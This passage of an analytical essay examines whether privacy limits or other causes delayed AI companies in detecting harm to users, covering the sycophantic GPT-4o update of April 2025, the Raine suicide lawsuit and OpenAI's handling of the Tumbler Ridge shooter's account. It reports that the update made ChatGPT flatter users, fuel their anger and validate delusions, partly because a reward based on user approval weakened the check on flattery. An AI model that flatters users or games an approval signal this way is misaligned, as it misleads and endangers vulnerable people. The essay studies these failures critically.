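The tracking study's four-month delay was short for research, but a harm can develop in ten weeks. Much of the delay came from analysis and writing, which a company's safety team could shorten. The software had already produced its labels, so someone could have checked the upward trends every week.

Moore and colleagues spent about five months collecting donated logs and published about two months later. They did not start until six months after the emails reached OpenAI's leaders. A company could now apply the 28 codes to its own logs without recruiting participants.

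## Whether privacy limits caused the delays

A privacy rule may have stopped a company from searching its logs sooner even if it had the technical ability, so each known case raises the same four questions: whether the data existed, whether the company could link the sessions, whether a person or program reviewed them, and whether any finding led to action. A company that deleted the chats would have to keep more data to detect similar harms in future, but one that read them and did nothing already had the information it needed. Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits against OpenAI and consists of one side's allegations.

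### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

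Staff took only two days to detect the problem, and they needed neither old chats nor linked sessions to do so. OpenAI's decision to release the update is harder to explain. The update generally did well on the prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but flattery was not on their list of things to check, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' unease and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

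User approval probably helped cause the problem too. Developers train a model by rewarding the replies they want more of, and for this update OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. An A/B test that also relies on approval can't reveal such a mistake, because if people like flattery, the more flattering model does well in both training and the test.

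The New York Times investigation suggests a commercial motive. According to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about that spring's model, but the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. Nothing in OpenAI's own account suggests that a privacy rule kept anyone from noticing. In its first explanation, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT "evolve over time". OpenAI thus came close to admitting that it had overlooked a cumulative harm, and the fault it described was in what it chose to measure.

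Withdrawing the update solved only part of the problem. The emails about cosmic revelations had reached OpenAI's leaders in March, so earlier versions of GPT-4o must already have been producing such conversations. OpenAI noticed the April change within a weekend, but it did not publish an estimate of how many users showed signs of psychosis or mania until late October, seven months after the emails. Comparing one week's traffic with the previous week's can reveal a sudden change, but it misses a steady harm because the harm is present in both weeks.

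### The flagged messages in the Raine case

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before that update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI. Their *First Amended Complaint* alleges that he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late fall. It also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. Flagged messages allegedly rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, according to the complaint, he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT, and its memory feature had recorded that he was 16 and that the chatbot was his "primary lifeline".

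If those figures are right, a crude count of flags per account would probably have drawn attention to this user well before he reached 20 a week. Someone who averages 2.5 flagged messages a week, each independent of the others, would reach eight in one week only about once in four and a half years. Real messages are not independent, because one bad evening can produce several, so a threshold of eight would raise false alarms more often than that. The 23 messages above 90% would have justified a closer look without any linking.

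The source of the scores is uncertain. The Raines describe them as records that OpenAI's systems made in real time, but they also refer to the Moderation API, a classifier that OpenAI offers to outside developers. Their lawyers could have run some of the chats through it afterwards. In that case, the scores would show that OpenAI had a tool capable of flagging the messages, but not that its systems flagged them at the time.

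The complaint also alleges that the classifier scored the last photograph the boy uploaded, which showed his preparations, at 0% for self-harm risk. Anyone who had read his previous week of chats would have understood the photograph at once, but software that judges each item alone may have treated it as a picture of an ordinary object.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company told the court that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts dating from years before he first used it. This may be a good answer on causation, but it weakens the argument that the danger was hidden. If the chatbot recommended help that often, it was responding to signs of danger, which OpenAI's software could have passed to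 a person.

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its reviewers could report threats against other people to the police, but that it did not refer self-harm cases, in order "to respect people's privacy". So privacy played a part here as a reason not to act on a danger that software could already detect.

It is reasonable for a company to want to keep the police away from people in despair, but it can tell someone else. OpenAI began notifying parents in the fall of 2025 and contacts chosen by adult users in May 2026, in both cases without sharing the chats. It did not have to weaken its promises about reading or keeping chats much, since trained reviewers see only the cases that software has picked out. It could probably have built both features earlier if it had made them a priority.

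### The account in Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at the local secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company had found the account in June 2025 through its efforts to detect abuse, in the category "furtherance of violent activities". It considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so.

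In this case, people had read the chats. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarized by The Peak, the conversations described several scenarios involving gun violence. Some OpenAI employees thought the shooter intended to commit real violence, and several urged senior leaders to tell the police. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's allegation that the review team recommended a referral and management refused. Earlier that month, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school had filed their own suits, alleging a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). No court has tested these claims. OpenAI has asked for dozens of the victims'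 claims to be dismissed, arguing that they belong in a British Columbian court.

Outsiders can't judge how good the decision was because they have not seen the chats. The provincial government, which is suing over the shooting, asked for them, and OpenAI refused. This is an odd result if privacy limits are seen as protecting users from a company, since the company has already read the chats and the user is dead.

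The ban meant OpenAI could no longer follow a user who worried its staff, and she got around it by opening a second account. Anything she wrote there started a new history, separate from the one reviewers knew. This happened because OpenAI had no reliable way of recognizing her, not because a rule prevented it from linking the accounts. But recognizing banned users would reduce privacy, since a company has to check identities or track devices to know whether a new customer is one of them. By April 2026 OpenAI was describing steps to detect and stop new accounts opened by people it had banned.

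OpenAI has since changed its threshold. It wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that mental health and behavioral experts now help with difficult cases, and that its criteria allow for users who never mention the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new rules, OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025. Altman apologized to the town in April 2026. The province's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

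The letter is the best evidence on what held OpenAI back. The same chats that fell short of the threshold in 2025 would meet it now, so OpenAI needed a different rule about when to act. But OpenAI wrote the new criteria knowing what had happened, and a company in that position will naturally choose criteria that would have caught the case. OpenAI did not say in the letter how many harmless people it would report to the police under the new criteria.

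### Where the limits did bind

The clearest example of a privacy limit hiding something is the Claude study's restriction to single transcripts. Sharma and colleagues argue in that study that repeated distortions compound, because a person who acts on a false belief ends up in situations that reflect it and may drift away from what he values without realizing it. With only single transcripts, they could not measure this process.

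Two other limits should, in principle, hide harm. When a business customer has zero data retention, the model's developer has no text to search, and temporary or deleted chats are usually erased within 72 hours or 30 days. Neither limit was decisive in any well-known case.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a case becomes known only if the chats survive. The Raines say that ChatGPT's role in their son's death would have stayed hidden if they had not searched his devices. If he had used temporary chats, they might have found nothing, and the 377 messages might never have been counted. The delusion logs that Moore and colleagues collected have the same bias, since people cannot donate chats that no longer exist. In known cases, the data will therefore nearly always have existed, whether or not it did in other cases.

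This leaves open how many harms have yet to be discovered, but it does little to defend the companies over the known harms, where they had the chats.

### Other explanations for the delay

One rival explanation for the delays is that nobody had defined the harm. Figures that OpenAI published in October 2025 fit this explanation fairly well. OpenAI compared a new version of GPT-5 with the August version on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations each.

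| Subject of the test | August version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% of replies as intended | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |
| Psychosis, mania and related problems | 27% | 92% |

The August version did best on suicide, for which OpenAI had long had safety measures, and worst on psychosis and mania. The new version, dated about seven weeks later, closed most of the gap after OpenAI and its clinicians wrote down what a good reply looked like. The three tests may differ in difficulty, and scores rise when a company trains and grades a model by the same guide. Still, a shortage of data seems unlikely to have caused a gap that narrowed that much in seven weeks.

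Privacy limits explain the delays less well for flattery and attachment. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged flattery before the April update, and staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Research on emotional reliance was also under way but was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI did not announce until October that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests.

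Defenders of the privacy explanation can reply that weak linking between a user's sessions makes a harm harder to define in the first place. Someone who never sees two of those sessions side by side is unlikely to think of a harm that consists in the difference between them. The study of Claude supports this, since the team narrowed its concept to fit a single chat.

Privacy limits are a weaker excuse for OpenAI, because its tracking of voice users in late 2024 shows that it had the tools and evidently thought its policies allowed such tracking. Even there, privacy limits may have discouraged some research. Privacy reviews do not stop a determined team, but they add work to following up a vague hunch, and the first sign of a new harm is often no more than that. This effect is hard to measure because nobody records the studies that researchers decided weren't worth the paperwork.

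Companies had also designed their detection systems to look for acute danger. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its first measures had prioritized acute self-harm. It gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically says he is invincible and can drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognize the danger and might encourage him by asking curious questions. People in that state often feel wonderful, so a system that looks for despair will miss them no matter how many of their sessions it can read. Starting with the most urgent cases was sensible, but that choice alone would have been enough to delay the discovery of gradual harms.

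Companies also lacked health outcomes to compare with their chats. OpenAI can see that a user has written 300 messages about physics, but not that he later lost his job or went to hospital. Reporters had to gather that information. The New York Times identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*. Without such outcomes, a company can't learn which flattering chats end badly. Expert opinion is an imperfect substitute, because the clinicians who judged ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

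Medical confidentiality is another privacy limit. Hospitals do not send records to chatbot companies, and few patients would want them to. A study can avoid this problem by asking volunteers for both their chats and their health information, as the 28-day trial did with its questionnaires.

The last explanation is cost. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Spending ten minutes a week on each of them would take 5,000 trained full-time reviewers for that one category. If the reviewers referred 1% of the cases to the police, they would make 12,000 referrals a week. Even a company that wanted to act would have to choose a small fraction of these people. Reducing flattery may instead mean losing some of the users who keep coming back.

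Cost and priorities seem to explain the April release, and the lack of any route to a human in the Raine case, better than privacy does. For delusions, most of the delay before March 2025 was probably due to the lack of a definition and to alarms that were set to detect despair. After the emails arrived, these two causes explain less of the delay with each month that passed.

### Whether to tell the police or the family

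The families of victims and the government of British Columbia want companies to monitor at-risk users more closely and report them sooner. The province argues in its suit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". There is a similar argument about suicide. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a 29-year-old woman who asked ChatGPT to help write her suicide note. The chatbot did not encourage her, but it did not report the danger to anyone. According to Axios, a human therapist would have had to report it.

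The comparison with a therapist is a fair challenge, but a reviewer at OpenAI has less information. A therapist has met the patient, can ask follow-up questions and knows whether she writes fiction, while the reviewer has only text from a stranger. A wrong call by the reviewer can send armed officers to a healthy person's home.

Ordinary users quickly objected on privacy grounds when OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police. Al-Sibai reported on the site Futurism that people were incensed. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or those near its own headquarters. OpenAI can find the user's local police only if it knows where the user is, so closer monitoring of chats tends to require more data about the person.

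OpenAI made a similar argument in its own defense. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, it warned that "over-enforcement" could distress young people and invade their privacy, according to MobileSyrup, a Canadian technology site. The warning deserves to be taken seriously, even though OpenAI had an interest in making it. But it is about careless reporting, and according to accounts of the case, some of the staff who had read the user's chats wanted to report her.

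In September 2025 Altman said that OpenAI puts safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teenagers. ChatGPT was not to discuss suicide with them, even in creative writing. If a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities. For adults, Altman wants conversations with AI to be legally protected like those with doctors and lawyers. The exceptions would be automated monitoring for serious misuse and possible human review of threats to life.

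A 16-year-old in Adam Raine's position should therefore get a different response today, if the system knows his age. OpenAI said it would estimate age from how people use ChatGPT and might ask for identification in some places, which Altman called a privacy compromise for adults that was worth making. A system for finding gradual harm would also draw conclusions about people from their behavior. OpenAI was evidently willing to infer users' ages this way before it used the same approach to detect their decline.

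The Next Web (2026) points out that the changes OpenAI promised Canada are voluntary and that the company can reverse them at any time. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a Florida case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A company can promise to report threats and deny that the law requires it without contradicting itself, but users and police then depend on its willingness to keep reporting them.

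Notifying a contact whom an adult user has chosen in advance is the most promising compromise for suicide, because the user has agreed to it and the police are not involved. It would help less with gradual harms. OpenAI sends these notices only about self-harm, and a man who has come to distrust his brother is unlikely to name him as his contact. Even a friend he did name would struggle to act on a message saying that the man seems more certain of things than he used to be.

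In the table below, the entries on the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases rest partly on allegations.

| Case | Did the data exist? | Could sessions be linked? | Did anyone or anything look? | Did a finding lead to action? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | Not needed | Yes; testers had doubts before release, and staff saw the problem within days | Not before release; OpenAI withdrew the update within days |
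| Delusions, from March 2025 | Yes, except for chats that users deleted | Yes; OpenAI had tracked accounts in late 2024 | Not systematically at first | Slowly; first estimates and standard tests in October 2025 |
| Adam Raine | Yes | Yes, within one account | Software allegedly flagged 377 messages; no sign of human review | The chatbot suggested help, but no alert went to a person |
| Tumbler Ridge | Yes | Within the first account; the second started a new history | Yes, both software and staff | A ban, but no report to the police |
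| Claude study by Sharma and colleagues | Yes | No, because of privacy restrictions | Yes, one transcript at a time | A published study that could not measure harm over many sessions |
| Business traffic under zero data retention | Not after processing | No, until the new systems of 2026 | Classifiers, one request at a time | No well-known case |
| Temporary and deleted chats | Usually for 72 hours to 30 days | Only briefly | Safety checks can run while copies last | No well-known case |
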